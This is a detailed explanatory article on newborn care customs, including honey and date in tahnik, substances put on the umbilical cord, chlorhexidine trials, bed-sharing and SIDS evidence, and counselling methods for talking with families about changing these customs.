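A smear of date technically ends exclusive breastfeeding, though it replaces almost no milk. Delaying the first feed by half a day until the right relative arrives would matter more, since WHO recommends starting breastfeeding within an hour of birth. Gatrad and Sheikh describe doing tahnik before the first feed only as preferable, so the baby can have milk while the family waits. If a family plans to use a shop-bought *ghutti*, the assistant should ask what is in it, as with gripe water.

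Parents often ask only after a relative has already given honey. IBTPP's *No Honey Brochure* (2025), from California's infant botulism programme, says that a single exposure is unlikely to cause infant botulism, but Food Safety Focus' *Honey and Infant Botulism* (2025) describes a seven-month-old in mainland China who became ill after licking a spoon that had held an older sister's honey. The family should give no more and watch the baby for several weeks. Constipation alone is common, but a baby who then develops weak sucking, drooping eyelids, a feeble cry or floppiness needs medical care immediately.

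The parents should tell the doctor about the honey without being asked. In the British case, doctors worked out the source only after learning about a soother dipped in honey. The information can also affect treatment, because some antibiotics, especially aminoglycosides, can break open the bacteria, release more toxin and worsen the paralysis.

### What families put on the cord

People occasionally put honey on the umbilical cord too. Al Yazeedi and colleagues cite a case in which a hospital treated a one-month-old's infected stump with medical-grade honey, and the baby then developed botulism through the wound.

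Other substances are far more common. *Chlorhexidine for umbilical cord care* lists ash, oil, butter, spice pastes and mud. *Cultural patterns and outcome of umbilical cord care among caregivers in Africa* adds herbs, leaves, cow dung and sand. In Morocco, families use oil with henna powder or kohl to dry the stump and make it fall off sooner.

Families usually choose a cord dressing based on how the stump looks. *An update on factors affecting umbilical cord care among mothers* explains that they use something greasy, such as petroleum jelly, cooking oil or breast milk, if the stump seems brittle, cracked or likely to bleed. They use other substances to dry a moist stump or to treat one that looks infected. Grandmothers and traditional birth attendants often recommend what to use. A family told to "keep it clean and dry" may take this to mean that nobody intends to treat the wound.

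A freshly cut cord gives bacteria from skin, faeces or soil a route into the body. They can infect the stump, a condition called omphalitis, and spread to the blood, causing sepsis that can kill a newborn within days. Dung and soil can also carry the bacteria that cause tetanus. *National chlorhexidine coverage and factors associated with newborn umbilical cord care* puts the death rate from omphalitis at 7% to 15%.

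Some substances applied to the cord stump are more dangerous than others. In a Nepalese study, the risk of infection was 29% higher in babies whose families applied mustard oil and 62% higher in those whose families applied other potentially unclean substances. Families may have applied more to stumps that already looked bad, so these figures could exaggerate the harm.

### Five trials of an antiseptic

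Chlorhexidine is a cheap antiseptic, also found in some mouthwashes. For cord care, health workers use a 4% solution or gel, which may be labeled 7.1% chlorhexidine digluconate. Five large trials, all in communities rather than hospitals, compared it with dry cord care (keeping the stump clean and putting nothing on it). In most of them, families or health workers applied chlorhexidine daily for about a week, or for up to two weeks in Pakistan. One group in Bangladesh received it only on the day of birth.

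The table gives deaths in the first month per 1,000 babies. The figures for Nepal and Pakistan come from *Efficacy of umbilical cord cleansing with a single application of 4% chlorhexidine*, the protocol for a later trial in Uganda. The others come from the trials' own reports: Arifeen and colleagues (2012) for Bangladesh, Semrau and colleagues (2016) for Zambia, and Sazawal and colleagues (2016) for Pemba, an island in Tanzania.

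| Trial | Dry care | Chlorhexidine | Risk ratio (95% confidence interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nepal | 19.3 | 14.6 | 0.76 (0.55 to 1.04) |
| Bangladesh, one application | 28.3 | 22.5 | 0.80 (0.65 to 0.98) |
| Bangladesh, daily | 28.3 | 26.6 | 0.94 (0.78 to 1.14) |
| Pakistan | 36.1 | 22.8 | 0.62 (0.45 to 0.85) |
| Zambia | 13.6 | 15.2 | 1.12 (0.88 to 1.44) |
| Pemba | 11.7 | 10.5 | 0.90 (0.74 to 1.09) |

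Together, the Asian trials suggested that chlorhexidine cut newborn deaths by 23%, but the African trials found no clear benefit. *Postnatal interventions to support newborn survival*, a 2026 review, pooled the community trials and found a 12% reduction, which could be due to chance (risk ratio 0.88, 0.73 to 1.05).

The settings differed in ways that would affect how much an antiseptic helps. Most of the Asian babies were born at home, whereas about 64% of the Zambian births took place in health facilities, where staff are more likely to cut the cord with a clean blade. Far fewer babies died in the African comparison groups than in the Asian ones, so there were probably fewer deaths from infection for an antiseptic to prevent. Where families already keep the cord clean, an antiseptic also replaces fewer unclean dressings.

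Chance may account for some of the gap. The Pemba result is compatible with a 23% reduction, though the Zambian one is not. In Bangladesh, one application appeared to work better than seven, which makes little biological sense and suggests that at least one of the two estimates is inaccurate.

The drop in infections gives a rough check on the size of the benefit. In Nepal, omphalitis fell from 62.7 to 30.1 per 1,000 babies. If 7% to 15% of these infections are fatal, that drop would save two to five lives per 1,000, and the trial recorded 4.7 fewer deaths. In Pakistan, omphalitis fell from 75.9 to 31.7 per 1,000, which should save three to seven lives, but the trial recorded 13.3 fewer deaths. Some babies may have died of sepsis that entered through a healthy-looking stump. If not, the Pakistani trial probably overestimated the benefit.

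### WHO's advice, and the eye injuries

WHO's advice has changed with the evidence. In 1999 it considered antiseptics generally unnecessary, but possibly suitable where hygiene was poor. In 2014, after the Asian trials, it recommended daily chlorhexidine for a week for babies born at home in places with at least 30 newborn deaths per 1,000 births. It now recommends clean, dry cord care in general, and daily chlorhexidine in the first week only where people commonly put harmful substances such as animal dung on the cord (WHO, 2022).

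WHO's current rule depends on local custom instead of the death rate. This is a reasonable reading of the trials, but none of them randomised families according to what they would otherwise have put on the cord, so WHO is inferring that the antiseptic helps most when it replaces something dirty. The rule is also unclear about substances such as mustard oil, which seems to be less harmful than dung and is much more common in parts of South Asia.

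In Kenya, bottles of the antiseptic chlorhexidine looked like eye-drop bottles, and some mothers put it in their babies' eyes. At the strength used for cord care, it is toxic to the cornea, the clear front of the eye, and can cause permanent loss of sight, according to Mwangi and Gichangi (2019) in *Medication error affecting newborns' sight*. The paper describes several reports but gives no rate, so it can't be used to weigh injuries against lives saved. But where dry care works just as well, using chlorhexidine isn't worth the risk of blinding even one baby.

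The mistake is partly due to packaging. A tube of gel looks less like eye drops, and a single-dose pack wouldn't leave a half-used bottle in the house for a week. The Ugandan trial was designed to test a single application. If one application is enough, single-dose packs would be practical.

### What to find out about the cord

An assistant should ask where the baby was born, what relatives usually put on the cord, and what the local clinic advises. Dry care is enough for a baby born in a British hospital whose family doesn't plan to put anything on the cord, and buying an antiseptic online would add a risk for no likely benefit. If the baby is born at home in a village where people put dung on the cord, the family should ask a health worker for chlorhexidine made for cord care rather than use a household antiseptic of unknown strength.

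If the family has the right product, the assistant should tell them to apply it only to the stump and the skin around its base, and to store it away from any eye medicine. If some gets into an eye, they should rinse the eye immediately with plenty of clean water and go to a hospital. If the stump has pus or a bad smell, or the surrounding skin is red and swollen, the baby needs to see a health worker that day. A newborn who also has a fever, feels cold, feeds poorly or is unusually sleepy needs emergency care.

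If a grandmother has already put something on the stump, the family can gently wash it off with clean water, dry the stump and watch for these signs. The assistant should ask what she used, because a dab of breast milk is much less worrying than dung. If it was dung, it is also important to find out whether the mother had tetanus vaccinations.

### When a replacement helps

A replacement has to serve the family's purpose. Date works in place of honey for tahnik because the sweetness, the elder and the prayer all remain, and because many Muslims already consider date the proper choice. It works much less well for an Omani mother treating a cough, because date isn't the medicine she wants. For the cord, chlorhexidine gives a worried grandmother something to apply, which dry care doesn't, but it may still disappoint families who use henna to make the stump fall off quickly.

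The substitute also has to be safer in the hands of the people who will use it. Trial staff taught families how to apply chlorhexidine, but a mother with an unlabelled bottle at night has no such help. A clean paste of date is safer than a piece chewed by someone with an infection. An assistant that suggests only "use date" or "use chlorhexidine" leaves out the instructions that prevent these harms.

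The benefit of a replacement depends on what the family would otherwise do. Chlorhexidine is worth offering in place of dung, but a family that already leaves the cord alone doesn't need it. Nor does a family that has never practised tahnik need to give date to a newborn. An assistant should therefore ask about the custom before suggesting a replacement, or it may introduce a practice the family didn't have.

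Families also need access to the replacement. *A Report of At-Scale Distribution of Chlorhexidine Digluconate 7.1% Gel* (Orobaton, Abegunde and colleagues, 2015) describes how the government of Sokoto, a state in northern Nigeria, supplied chlorhexidine gel for 36,404 newborns through 244 local committees and more than 3,400 community volunteers. This is good evidence that a poor region can distribute the gel widely, but the delivery figures don't show how many families gave up the older dressings, and some may have used both. The evidence for date has a similar gap, because Harun and colleagues asked scholars whether families are permitted to replace honey but didn't examine whether families would do so.

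## Sharing a bed with a baby

American paediatricians tell parents not to share a bed with a baby, while the NHS tells them how to do it more safely. Both warn against sleeping with a baby on a sofa or after drinking. They disagree about a sober, non-smoking mother in an ordinary bed with a healthy baby. Much of the disagreement comes from two studies of sudden infant death syndrome (SIDS), the sudden, unexplained death of an apparently healthy baby.

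### How many families do it, and why

On a given night, 20% to 25% of American and British babies under three months spend at least part of the night in a parent's bed, according to *Bedsharing and Breastfeeding* (Blair, Ball and colleagues, 2019), a protocol from the Academy of Breastfeeding Medicine, a doctors' association. More than 40% of babies in Western countries do so at some point in their first three months. Broader questions produce higher figures. In a 2023 survey of more than 3,400 new parents by the Lullaby Trust, a British charity that works to prevent SIDS, nine in ten had slept with their baby at some point, according to BreakingNews.ie's *Safer Sleep Week*. The charity's definition of co-sleeping includes sleeping together on sofas and chairs.

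German guidance advises against bed-sharing, but *Implementation of safe infant sleep recommendations during night-time sleep* (2023) reports that 22.7% of breastfed babies in a German cohort shared a bed, compared with 5.6% of other babies. Bed-sharing is also common among Swedes, Asian Americans and Hispanic Americans, who all have low rates of SIDS, and among New Zealand's Māori, who have had very high rates. Differences in smoking, poverty and premature birth may explain much of the gap in SIDS rates.

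Parents say that sharing a bed makes night feeds easier, comforts the baby and lets everyone sleep. For many it is also part of their culture or religion. Some want to keep the baby safe from vermin, gunfire or earthquakes, and some believe it prevents SIDS. Others have nowhere else to put the baby. *Interventions to Improve Safer Sleep Practices in Families With Children* describes an American crib giveaway in which 38% of participants had no crib when they enrolled and would have shared a bed. Many parents fall asleep unintentionally while feeding.

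Mothers who share a bed breastfeed more often at night and for more months, but this doesn't prove that bed-sharing is the cause. Women who before the birth were most determined to breastfeed are also more likely to share a bed. *Postnatal care*, a guideline for the NHS from the National Institute for Health and Care Excellence (NICE), describes the causal link as uncertain. The best evidence for a causal effect comes from a randomised trial on a maternity ward, in which babies in a separate bassinet fed less than half as often as babies in the mother's bed or in a sidecar, a cot attached to the bed. The sidecar result suggests that being within reach matters more than sharing a mattress, at least in the first days.

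### What the authorities advise

*Sleep-Related Infant Deaths* (Moon, Carlin and Hand, 2022), the American Academy of Pediatrics' current position, recommends that babies sleep in their parents' room on a separate surface, ideally for at least six months. NICE (2021) tells midwives and health visitors to discuss with parents how to share a bed more safely. The Lullaby Trust's *The safest place* gives parents similar advice, but says more firmly that a cot is safer.

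| Source | Healthy full-term baby, no known hazards | Strongest warnings |
|---|---|---|
| American Academy of Pediatrics (2022) | Cannot recommend bed-sharing under any circumstances | Smoking, alcohol, sedatives, exhaustion, soft surfaces |
| NICE (2021) | Discuss how to do it more safely | Low birth weight; a parent who smokes, has had two or more units of alcohol, or has taken recreational drugs or medicine that causes drowsiness |
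| The Lullaby Trust (current advice) | A separate cot is safest, but prepare the bed anyway | Sofas and armchairs; any alcohol |
| Academy of Breastfeeding Medicine (2019) | Evidence doesn't show that it causes SIDS in breastfed babies | Sofas, alcohol, drugs, smoking, soft bedding, premature birth |

Other countries also disagree about bed-sharing. *Bedsharing may partially explain the reduced risk of sleep-related death* (2022) reports that authorities in Spain and Norway, like those in the UK, no longer advise against it when there are no hazards. Canadian guidance, like Germany's, opposes it.

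The American Academy of Pediatrics advises against bed sharing, but it accepts that parents fall asleep while feeding and says that an adult bed is then less hazardous than a sofa or armchair. It uses "bed sharing" to mean sleeping together on any surface, including a sofa. Moon and colleagues' statement that bed sharing nearly triples the risk of sudden death therefore covers sofas and armchairs as well as beds. An assistant that repeats this figure to a parent asking about a bed would mislead her.

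The same statement groups hazards by how much they raise the risk. It puts a healthy full-term baby under four months in the "5 to 10 times" group and a premature baby in the "2 to 5 times" group. Taken literally, these groupings would mean the premature baby is safer. The estimates come from different studies, so an assistant shouldn't use them to rank babies or multiply them together.

### Why two studies disagree

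The American Academy of Pediatrics cites a 2013 study by Carpenter and colleagues. In its protocol, the Academy of Breastfeeding Medicine prefers *Bed-Sharing in the Absence of Hazardous Circumstances*, a 2014 study by Blair, Sidebotham and colleagues. This is not an independent endorsement, because Peter Blair was the lead author of both the study and the protocol.

Both teams compared babies who had died of SIDS with living babies of similar ages. SIDS is rare, so an odds ratio of 2 means roughly twice the risk. The odds ratios in the table are for babies who shared a bed with their parents without the hazards each team considered. Carpenter's are for breastfed babies only.

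| | Carpenter and colleagues (2013) | Blair and colleagues (2014) |
|---|---|---|
| Babies who died | 1,472 | 400 |
| Living babies | 4,679 | 1,386 |
| Place and period | Europe and New Zealand, 1987–2003 | England, 1993–96 and 2003–06 |
| Mother's recent drinking | Missing from three of five datasets | Recorded in both studies |
| Compared with | A cot in the parents' room | Any baby sleeping apart, including in another room |
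| Odds ratio, all ages (95% confidence interval) | 2.7 (1.4 to 5.3) | 1.1 (0.6 to 2.0) |
| Under about three months | 5.1 (2.3 to 11.4) | 1.6 (0.96 to 2.7) |
| Older babies | 1.0 (0.3 to 3.0) | 0.1 (0.01 to 0.5) |

Part of the gap comes from the choice of comparison group. Babies who sleep in a separate room have a higher risk of SIDS than babies in a cot beside their parents, so including them in the comparison group makes bed-sharing look safer. When Blair and colleagues accounted for separate rooms, their overall odds ratio rose from 1.1 to 1.6 (0.9 to 3.2).

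Smoking may also have biased the English result. The hazard-free group excluded babies who slept next to a smoker or someone who had drunk more than two units of alcohol. But the babies who slept apart could have had parents who smoked or drank, and the researchers don't list either factor among their adjustments for this comparison. Suppose half of the babies who slept apart had parents who smoked, and that smoking doubled their risk. The group's average risk would be 1.5 times that of non-smokers' babies, which would hide a real 50% increase from bed-sharing. Adjusting for education and the mother's age probably removed only some of this bias.

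Carpenter's study has a different weakness, which is that the team used statistical estimates where researchers had not asked about a mother's drinking or drug use. Critics replied that unrecorded drinking could explain some of the deaths. Carpenter's team went back to the original records and said neither alcohol nor drugs had contributed to any death in the key group of young, breastfed babies with non-smoking parents. Most of those records had some information about alcohol, but not about the mother's drinking in the previous 24 hours. Among only the babies with complete data, the odds ratio was 5.6, with a wide confidence interval of 1.6 to 20.3.

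Some of the other criticisms are less convincing. UNICEF UK (2013) took 2.7 as an average that included smokers and argued that the figure for non-smokers must be much lower. Carpenter's paper applies the 2.7 to breastfed babies with no other risk factors, though the abstract doesn't make this clear. The Academy of Breastfeeding Medicine objected that bed-sharing looked worse because the comparison babies were breastfed, slept on their backs and had no other risk factors. But the bed-sharing babies used for the 5.1 figure had the same advantages.

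The two teams' results are also closer than their conclusions. Once the English results account for separate rooms, an odds ratio of 2 is compatible with both studies. Neither study found an increased risk of SIDS after about three months when the main hazards were absent. The apparent protection in the English study depends on a single death among older babies, so an assistant shouldn't tell parents that bed-sharing protects older babies.

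These studies also don't measure every danger. The English researchers excluded deaths that a panel could explain, such as accidental suffocation. The American Academy of Pediatrics also counts those deaths, which is one reason its advice extends beyond three months.

### How large the risk is

"Five times the risk" can describe a common danger or a very rare one. Carpenter's team estimated that SIDS kills about 80 per million babies who are breastfed, sleep on their backs in a cot in the parents' room and have non-smoking parents. The estimate assumes a national SIDS rate of 500 per million births, a normal birth weight and a mother aged 26 to 30 having her second child. Multiplying 80 by each odds ratio gives a rough estimate of deaths per million for otherwise similar babies who regularly share a bed.

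| Odds ratio | SIDS deaths per million | Extra deaths per million (95% confidence interval) |
|---|---|---|
| Carpenter, 2.7 | 216 | 136 (32 to 344) |
| Blair, 1.6, allowing for separate rooms | 128 | 48 (8 fewer to 176 more) |
| Blair, 1.1, original comparison | 88 | 8 (32 fewer to 80 more) |

The first estimate implies one extra death for about every 7,400 babies, and the second implies one for about every 21,000. Neither figure accounts for the uncertainty in the 80, which could be anywhere from 50 to 140. Most of the extra risk falls in the first three months, and a family that shares a bed only occasionally takes on only a fraction of that risk.

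A parent and a health ministry can reasonably react differently to these numbers. Suppose a fifth of babies in a country with 600,000 births a year regularly share a bed with no known hazards. The first estimate implies about 16 extra deaths a year among those 120,000 babies, and the second about six. A ministry has good reason to try to prevent those deaths, while a mother may accept the risk to her own baby for the sake of sleep and breastfeeding. An assistant can give her the numbers without calling bed-sharing safe or reckless.

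The hazards matter much more. In the English study, sleeping with a baby on a sofa or chair was associated with 18 times the odds of death, as was sharing a bed with an adult who had drunk more than two units of alcohol. Of the 145 babies who died while sleeping with an adult, 121 (83%) had been on a sofa or chair, or beside someone who smoked or had been drinking.

### A basket for the parents' bed

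Māori families and health professionals in New Zealand developed the wahakura, a woven flax basket measuring 36 by 72 cm that lets a baby sleep in the parents' bed on a separate surface. It is a substitution, like giving a baby date in place of honey. *The provision of the baby box was associated with safe sleep practices* explains that efforts to reduce smoking had largely failed, and many Māori babies were dying in families that both smoked and shared a bed.

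Baddock and colleagues tested the wahakura in a randomised trial of about 200 mothers, published in 2017. *Predictors of breastfeeding duration in a predominantly Māori population in New Zealand* reports that researchers recruited the mothers between 2011 and 2013 through two midwifery practices in Hawke's Bay, mostly in deprived areas. Half received a wahakura and half a stand-alone bassinet. According to *Methodology and recruitment for a randomised controlled trial to evaluate the safety*, the team planned to compare the babies' temperature, oxygen levels, head covering and breastfeeding, and expected babies with a wahakura to spend less time directly on the parents' mattress.

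The Academy of Breastfeeding Medicine reports that the wahakura did not reduce unsafe sleep behaviour compared with the bassinet. But 22.5% of mothers in the wahakura group were breastfeeding at six months, versus 10.7% in the bassinet group (p = 0.04). If about 90 mothers in each group answered, that is a difference of only about ten mothers.

The trial was far too small to show whether the wahakura prevents deaths. Even if one baby in 1,000 died of SIDS, researchers would expect only 0.2 deaths among 200 babies. Both groups also received something safer than an adult mattress. The result suggests that a wahakura is a reasonable alternative to a bassinet, but doesn't show how much safer it is than ordinary bed-sharing.

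A plastic version, the Pēpi-Pod, is easier to mass-produce. *Beyond the rules*, a 2025 review, describes a trial with 211 women whose babies had risk factors such as exposure to smoke. Nearly half were using the pod at two months. Bed-sharing was still common, with rates of 61% at two months and 81% at four months. Most babies had outgrown the pod by four months, but they can use it in the early months, when the risk is highest.

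Māori SIDS deaths fell sharply between 2009 and 2012, especially in areas where health workers gave out the baskets and pods. Infant mortality also fell by 29% over time, but the programme included safe-sleep advice and other community work, so the drop can't be credited to the baskets alone. Families can get this advice at weaving sessions. *Pai te moe, pai te ora*, a 2026 study of Māori media, quotes a description of grandmothers, aunts and uncles who teach families to weave and remind them to put babies on their backs.

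Moon and colleagues found too little evidence to recommend for or against infant sleep devices used in the parents' bed. They say any such product should at least meet American safety standards for infant sleep products. An assistant shouldn't assume that a padded "baby nest" from an online shop is equivalent to a wahakura.

### Whether a simple ban works

An exhausted parent can remember "never share a bed" more easily than a list of conditions. The best evidence that such a message can change behaviour comes from the Netherlands. Carpenter's team reports that after a campaign against bed-sharing, the proportion of babies who shared a bed, even occasionally, fell from 13% in 1999 to under 5% in 2011. Breastfeeding increased over the same period. SIDS deaths fell from 0.12 to 0.09 per 1,000 births between 2000 and 2010, but they had already been falling. The Dutch advice was narrower than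 a total ban, since it applied only to the first months and allowed mothers to feed in bed.

Results from the United States are less encouraging. In one trial, high-risk families given extra advice against bed-sharing shared a bed as often as the control group, and the practice became more common in both groups over six months. National surveys from 1993 to 2010 also found that bed-sharing rose steadily among Black and Hispanic families, though nearly half of the caregivers surveyed had discussed it with a doctor.

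Carpenter's team argues that conditional advice isn't effective either, because many deaths still involve the hazards it names. The criticism is fair, but it applies equally to a ban that families ignore. Conditional advice also often fails to reach parents. In the Lullaby Trust's survey, only four in ten parents said a health professional had told them how to reduce the risk when co-sleeping. NICE now expects midwives and health visitors to give this advice at every routine postnatal contact.

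A ban can also discourage parents from telling a doctor where the baby sleeps. The Academy of Breastfeeding Medicine says stigma prevents honest discussion and makes surveys underestimate bed-sharing, but it doesn't estimate how many parents hide it. The claim is plausible, though the evidence for it is weaker than the evidence that families continue to share a bed.

The most serious objection is that parents who avoid the bed may fall asleep on a sofa. Blair and colleagues say that some bereaved families had done this after professionals told them not to share a bed, but they don't say how many. More than 40% of the parents in the Lullaby Trust's survey had fallen asleep with their baby on a sofa or armchair. The survey didn't establish how often those parents were trying to avoid the bed.

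By a rough calculation, a ban on bed-sharing could do harm if it moves even a small share of nights to a sofa. In the English study, the odds of SIDS were about 29 times as high on a sofa as in a cot in the parents' room. Suppose a ban persuades parents to give up 100 nights of hazard-free bed-sharing, for which Carpenter's odds ratio is 2.7. If the baby sleeps on a sofa for six of those nights and in a cot for the other 94, the total risk is about the same as before (6 × 29 + 94 = 268, against 270). More than six nights on a sofa would make the ban harmful. The limit is about two nights with an odds ratio of 1.6, and about 15 with Carpenter's 5.1 for the youngest babies. The sofa estimate is uncertain (11 to 76), and nobody has measured how many nights a ban moves to sofas.

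When a parent has been drinking, sharing an adult bed with a baby is about as dangerous as sharing a sofa, with an odds ratio of about 30, so every night the baby sleeps in a cot instead reduces the risk. An assistant can therefore firmly advise against bed-sharing in dangerous conditions without telling every family to avoid it.

### Facts that change the advice

An assistant should consider the baby's age first. Carpenter's team estimated an odds ratio of 8.3 at two weeks, even without other hazards, and the increase was no longer statistically significant after about 15 weeks. For a newborn, an assistant can recommend a cot beside the bed and explain that experts disagree about how much risk remains when there are no other hazards. Older babies can move around, so they still need protection from falls and gaps.

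An assistant should ask whether either parent smokes and whether the mother smoked during pregnancy. The American Academy of Pediatrics says that sharing a bed with a smoker is dangerous even if that person never smokes in bed. In the English study, sleeping next to a smoker had an odds ratio of 8.9 for babies under 98 days old and 1.4, not a clear increase, for older babies. Alcohol was dangerous for both age groups. NICE sets a limit of two units, which is about one pint of beer or a medium glass of wine. The Lullaby Trust advises a separate cot after any alcohol, a stricter rule that is easier to apply at night.

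A mother taking strong painkillers after a caesarean may not think of them as sedatives, so the assistant should ask about medicines by name. Tiredness is harder to assess. The American Academy of Pediatrics lists fatigue that makes a parent hard to rouse among the most serious hazards of bed-sharing, but almost every new parent is tired, so it is more useful to ask whether the mother is unusually tired tonight, for example because she has barely slept for two days.

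Premature birth and low birth weight are reasons to advise firmly against bed-sharing. In the English study, 20% of the babies who died while sleeping with an adult were premature, compared with 3.5% of the living babies who slept with one. NICE's recommendation lists low birth weight but not premature birth, because premature babies fall outside that guideline, though its committee knew they were at higher risk. An assistant that relies only on NICE's list could overlook the risk to a premature baby of normal weight.

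A parent who might fall asleep while feeding should feed in bed rather than on a sofa, even if she plans to use the cot. The mattress should be firm and flat, with no pillows or duvet near the baby. The NHS's *Safe sleep advice for babies* adds that the baby should lie on its back where it can't fall out or get trapped against the wall, with no other children or pets in the bed. If the parent falls asleep, she can move the baby back to the cot as soon as she wakes.

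## What trials show about changing customs respectfully

A family may ignore correct advice about water or honey because of how an assistant gives it. Clinicians have developed several methods for talking with people whose ideas about illness differ from their own, and researchers have tested some of these methods. Most of the trials concern breastfeeding or vaccines. In nearly all of them, a trained person spoke to a parent, often many times, so the trials are better evidence of what persuades families than of what one chatbot reply will do.

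### Asking what the family thinks

Kleinman, Eisenberg and Good (1978), in *Culture, Illness, and Care*, argued that doctors treat disease, a fault in the body, while patients suffer illness, the whole experience of being unwell. They described a woman recovering from heart failure in a Boston hospital who kept making herself vomit and urinating in her bed. Staff had told her she had "water in the lungs", and she was trying to drain it. She was the wife and daughter of plumbers, and she pictured her chest as connected by pipes to her mouth and bladder outlet. She stopped after someone asked her why she was doing it and explained the anatomy with diagrams.

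In their method, the clinician first asks what the patient thinks caused the problem, why it started when it did, how serious it is, what treatment the patient expects and what the patient fears most. The clinician then explains the medical view in plain words, compares the two accounts openly and negotiates a plan. The doctor need not object to harmless beliefs, such as when a patient will take an antibiotic but also wants to burn incense. If a patient refuses penicillin because it is a "hot" remedy for a "hot" disease, the doctor has to find a way to "neutralise" it or try to change the belief, which is much harder. In infant care, the clinician can accept an elder's prayer at the first feed but needs to negotiate about giving honey.

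Kleinman and his co-authors called the method provisional and said it needed clinical trials. Nearly three decades later, Kleinman and Benson (2006) wrote in *Anthropology in the Clinic* that robust research still did not support the large claims people made for "cultural competency". They also warned against stereotyping, describing clinicians in California who assumed that cultural beliefs explained why a Mexican father rarely brought his HIV-positive son to the clinic. The father understood HIV well, but he drove a bus for very low pay, often on late shifts, and had no time to come. An assistant that guesses a family's beliefs from a surname or country could make the same mistake. Kleinman and Benson recommend asking "What do you call this problem?" rather than asking what Mexicans call it.

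### The LEARN sequence

Berlin and Fowkes (1983), in *A Teaching Framework for Cross-cultural Health Care*, turned similar ideas into five steps for family doctors: listen, explain, acknowledge, recommend and negotiate. A doctor might use them with an Omani mother who gives her baby honey for a cough:

1. **Listen.** Ask what she thinks is causing the cough and what she hopes the honey will do.
2. **Explain.** Tell her about the spores in words that connect with something she already knows.
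3. **Acknowledge.** Say where the two of them agree, for instance that the cough needs attention, and where they differ.
4. **Recommend.** Suggest a plan that keeps as much of her own approach as is safe.
5. **Negotiate.** Settle what she will actually do, including what she will say to a relative who offers honey.

Ohio State University's *The LEARN Communication Model* suggests checking understanding by posing a problem, and advises against asking "Do you understand?" The doctor could ask this mother what she would do if someone dipped the baby's dummy in honey.

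Berlin and Fowkes report that clinicians who used the LEARN framework communicated better and that patients accepted treatment plans more readily. They base this on teaching experience rather than a trial. Few studies have tested the framework. *Health workforce cultural competency interventions*, a scoping review, found only two studies that had used both LEARN and Kleinman's questions, and called for studies that compare different kinds of training.

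### Motivational interviewing

Motivational interviewing began as a way to counsel people with drinking problems. The counsellor asks open questions, repeats back what the person seems to mean, asks permission before giving information, and draws out the person's own reasons for changing. *Communicating with parents about vaccination*, a 2012 framework for health professionals, warns against the "righting reflex", the urge to fix a mistaken view with facts and persuasion. In the protocol for one breastfeeding trial, *Mobile phone text messaging plus motivational interviewing versus usual care*, a research assistant meets each mother 2, 6 and 10 weeks after the birth, discusses problems and possible solutions, reinforces whatever the mother says in favour of breastfeeding, and affirms that the choice is hers.

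Researchers have tested this method more than the other two, mostly with vaccines. *A postpartum intervention for vaccination promotion by midwives using motivational interviews* (Verger, Cogordan and colleagues, 2023) reports a French randomised trial in which the interviews made new mothers less hesitant about vaccines. That is a change in attitude, and a less hesitant mother may still miss the vaccination appointment.

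The Canadian evidence includes actual vaccinations but has weaker comparisons. *A postpartum vaccination promotion intervention using motivational interviewing techniques* (Gagneur, Lemaître and colleagues, 2018) reported better short-term vaccine coverage after interviews on a Quebec maternity ward. A longer follow-up compared 1,140 infants whose mothers had the interview with 1,343 others. According to *Psychological mechanisms and interventions directed at vaccination attitudes*, the mothers in the comparison group either had been screened out by the researchers or had not consented. A mother who declines to talk about vaccines may already be less likely to vaccinate, so the two groups would probably have differed even without the interview.

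In *Promoting vaccination in maternity wards*, Gagneur, Battista and colleagues (2019) later measured mothers' attitudes in several hospitals before and after the interview. Hesitancy fell and more mothers intended to vaccinate, but this analysis had no comparison group. Some mothers may have given the answer they thought a friendly counsellor wanted.

### Counselling that changed how families feed babies

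Some of the largest changes in infant feeding came from a trial in Dhaka, Bangladesh, which Haider and colleagues published in 2000. They enrolled 726 pregnant women across 40 neighbourhoods and randomly assigned half of the neighbourhoods to receive counselling at home. Local mothers with ten days' training made up to 15 visits to each woman, from late pregnancy until her baby was five months old. At five months, 70% of the counselled mothers were breastfeeding exclusively, compared with 6% of the others. Among the counselled mothers, 31% had given their babies something else before the first breast milk, compared with 89% of the others.

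Other studies in Bangladesh had similar results. *Nutrition*, a review of research there, describes mothers whose partly breastfed or unbreastfed babies were taken to hospital with diarrhoea. By discharge, 60% of those who saw a breastfeeding counsellor were breastfeeding exclusively, compared with 6% of those who heard only routine health messages. *Peer counselling improves breastfeeding practices* (Ara, Khanam and colleagues, 2018) also reports a benefit in a trial of 350 mothers and babies in Dhaka's slums.

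In Haryana, northern India, Bhandari and colleagues (2003) tested whether existing workers could promote exclusive breastfeeding. They randomised eight communities and, in the intervention group, trained birth attendants, village nutrition workers and nurse-midwives to counsel mothers at home visits, vaccination sessions and weighing sessions. At three months, 79% of babies in the counselled communities were fed only breast milk, compared with 48% in the other communities. Their odds of recent diarrhoea were about a third lower. They also grew equally well, which matters for a grandmother who fears that breast milk alone will leave a baby thin.

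PROMISE-EBF tested a lighter programme in three African countries between 2006 and 2008. *Early infant feeding practices in three African countries* (Engebretsen, Nankabirwa and colleagues, 2014) reports what 2,579 mothers did in the first days after birth. The researchers randomised whole villages or neighbourhoods. Counsellors from the same areas trained for a week and offered each mother at least five visits, including one in late pregnancy. In each cell, the first figure is for mothers offered counselling and the second is for the others.

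| What mothers did | Burkina Faso | Uganda | South Africa |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gave anything besides breast milk in the first three days | 11% / 36% | 13% / 43% | 30% / 33% |
| Gave plain water | 4% / 22% | 5% / 10% | 6% / 6% |
| Gave sugar water | 2% / 2% | 8% / 32% | 8% / 11% |
| Threw away the first milk | 8% / 12% | 3% / 9% | 17% / 15% |
| Started breastfeeding within an hour | 4% / 3% | 55% / 41% | 47% / 51% |

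In Burkina Faso, the programme kept about one newborn in four from being given an early drink or food. Exclusive breastfeeding at 12 weeks rose from around 40% to 80% in Burkina Faso and Uganda. In South Africa it rose only from about 6% to 10%, according to the trial's main report in 2011. Unlike the Haryana trial, PROMISE-EBF found no reduction in diarrhoea.

These figures come from mothers' own accounts, usually about three weeks after the birth, and counsellors had told the mothers which answers were right, so the figures probably exaggerate the effect somewhat. But hardly any mothers in Burkina Faso claimed to have started breastfeeding within an hour, and more probably would have if they had only been repeating what they were taught. This makes the reported fall in early drinks more believable, and the evidence for it is better than the evidence for the West African campaign against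 water.

### Why the effects differed

Engebretsen and colleagues offer several explanations for the result in South Africa. In Burkina Faso and Uganda, communities helped to choose the counsellors. In South Africa, the researchers hired them through advertisements and interviews. These counsellors struggled to gain acceptance, although they lived in the area, and some feared rejection or worried about their safety. Formula was also more acceptable in South Africa than in the other two countries, where many families could not afford it.

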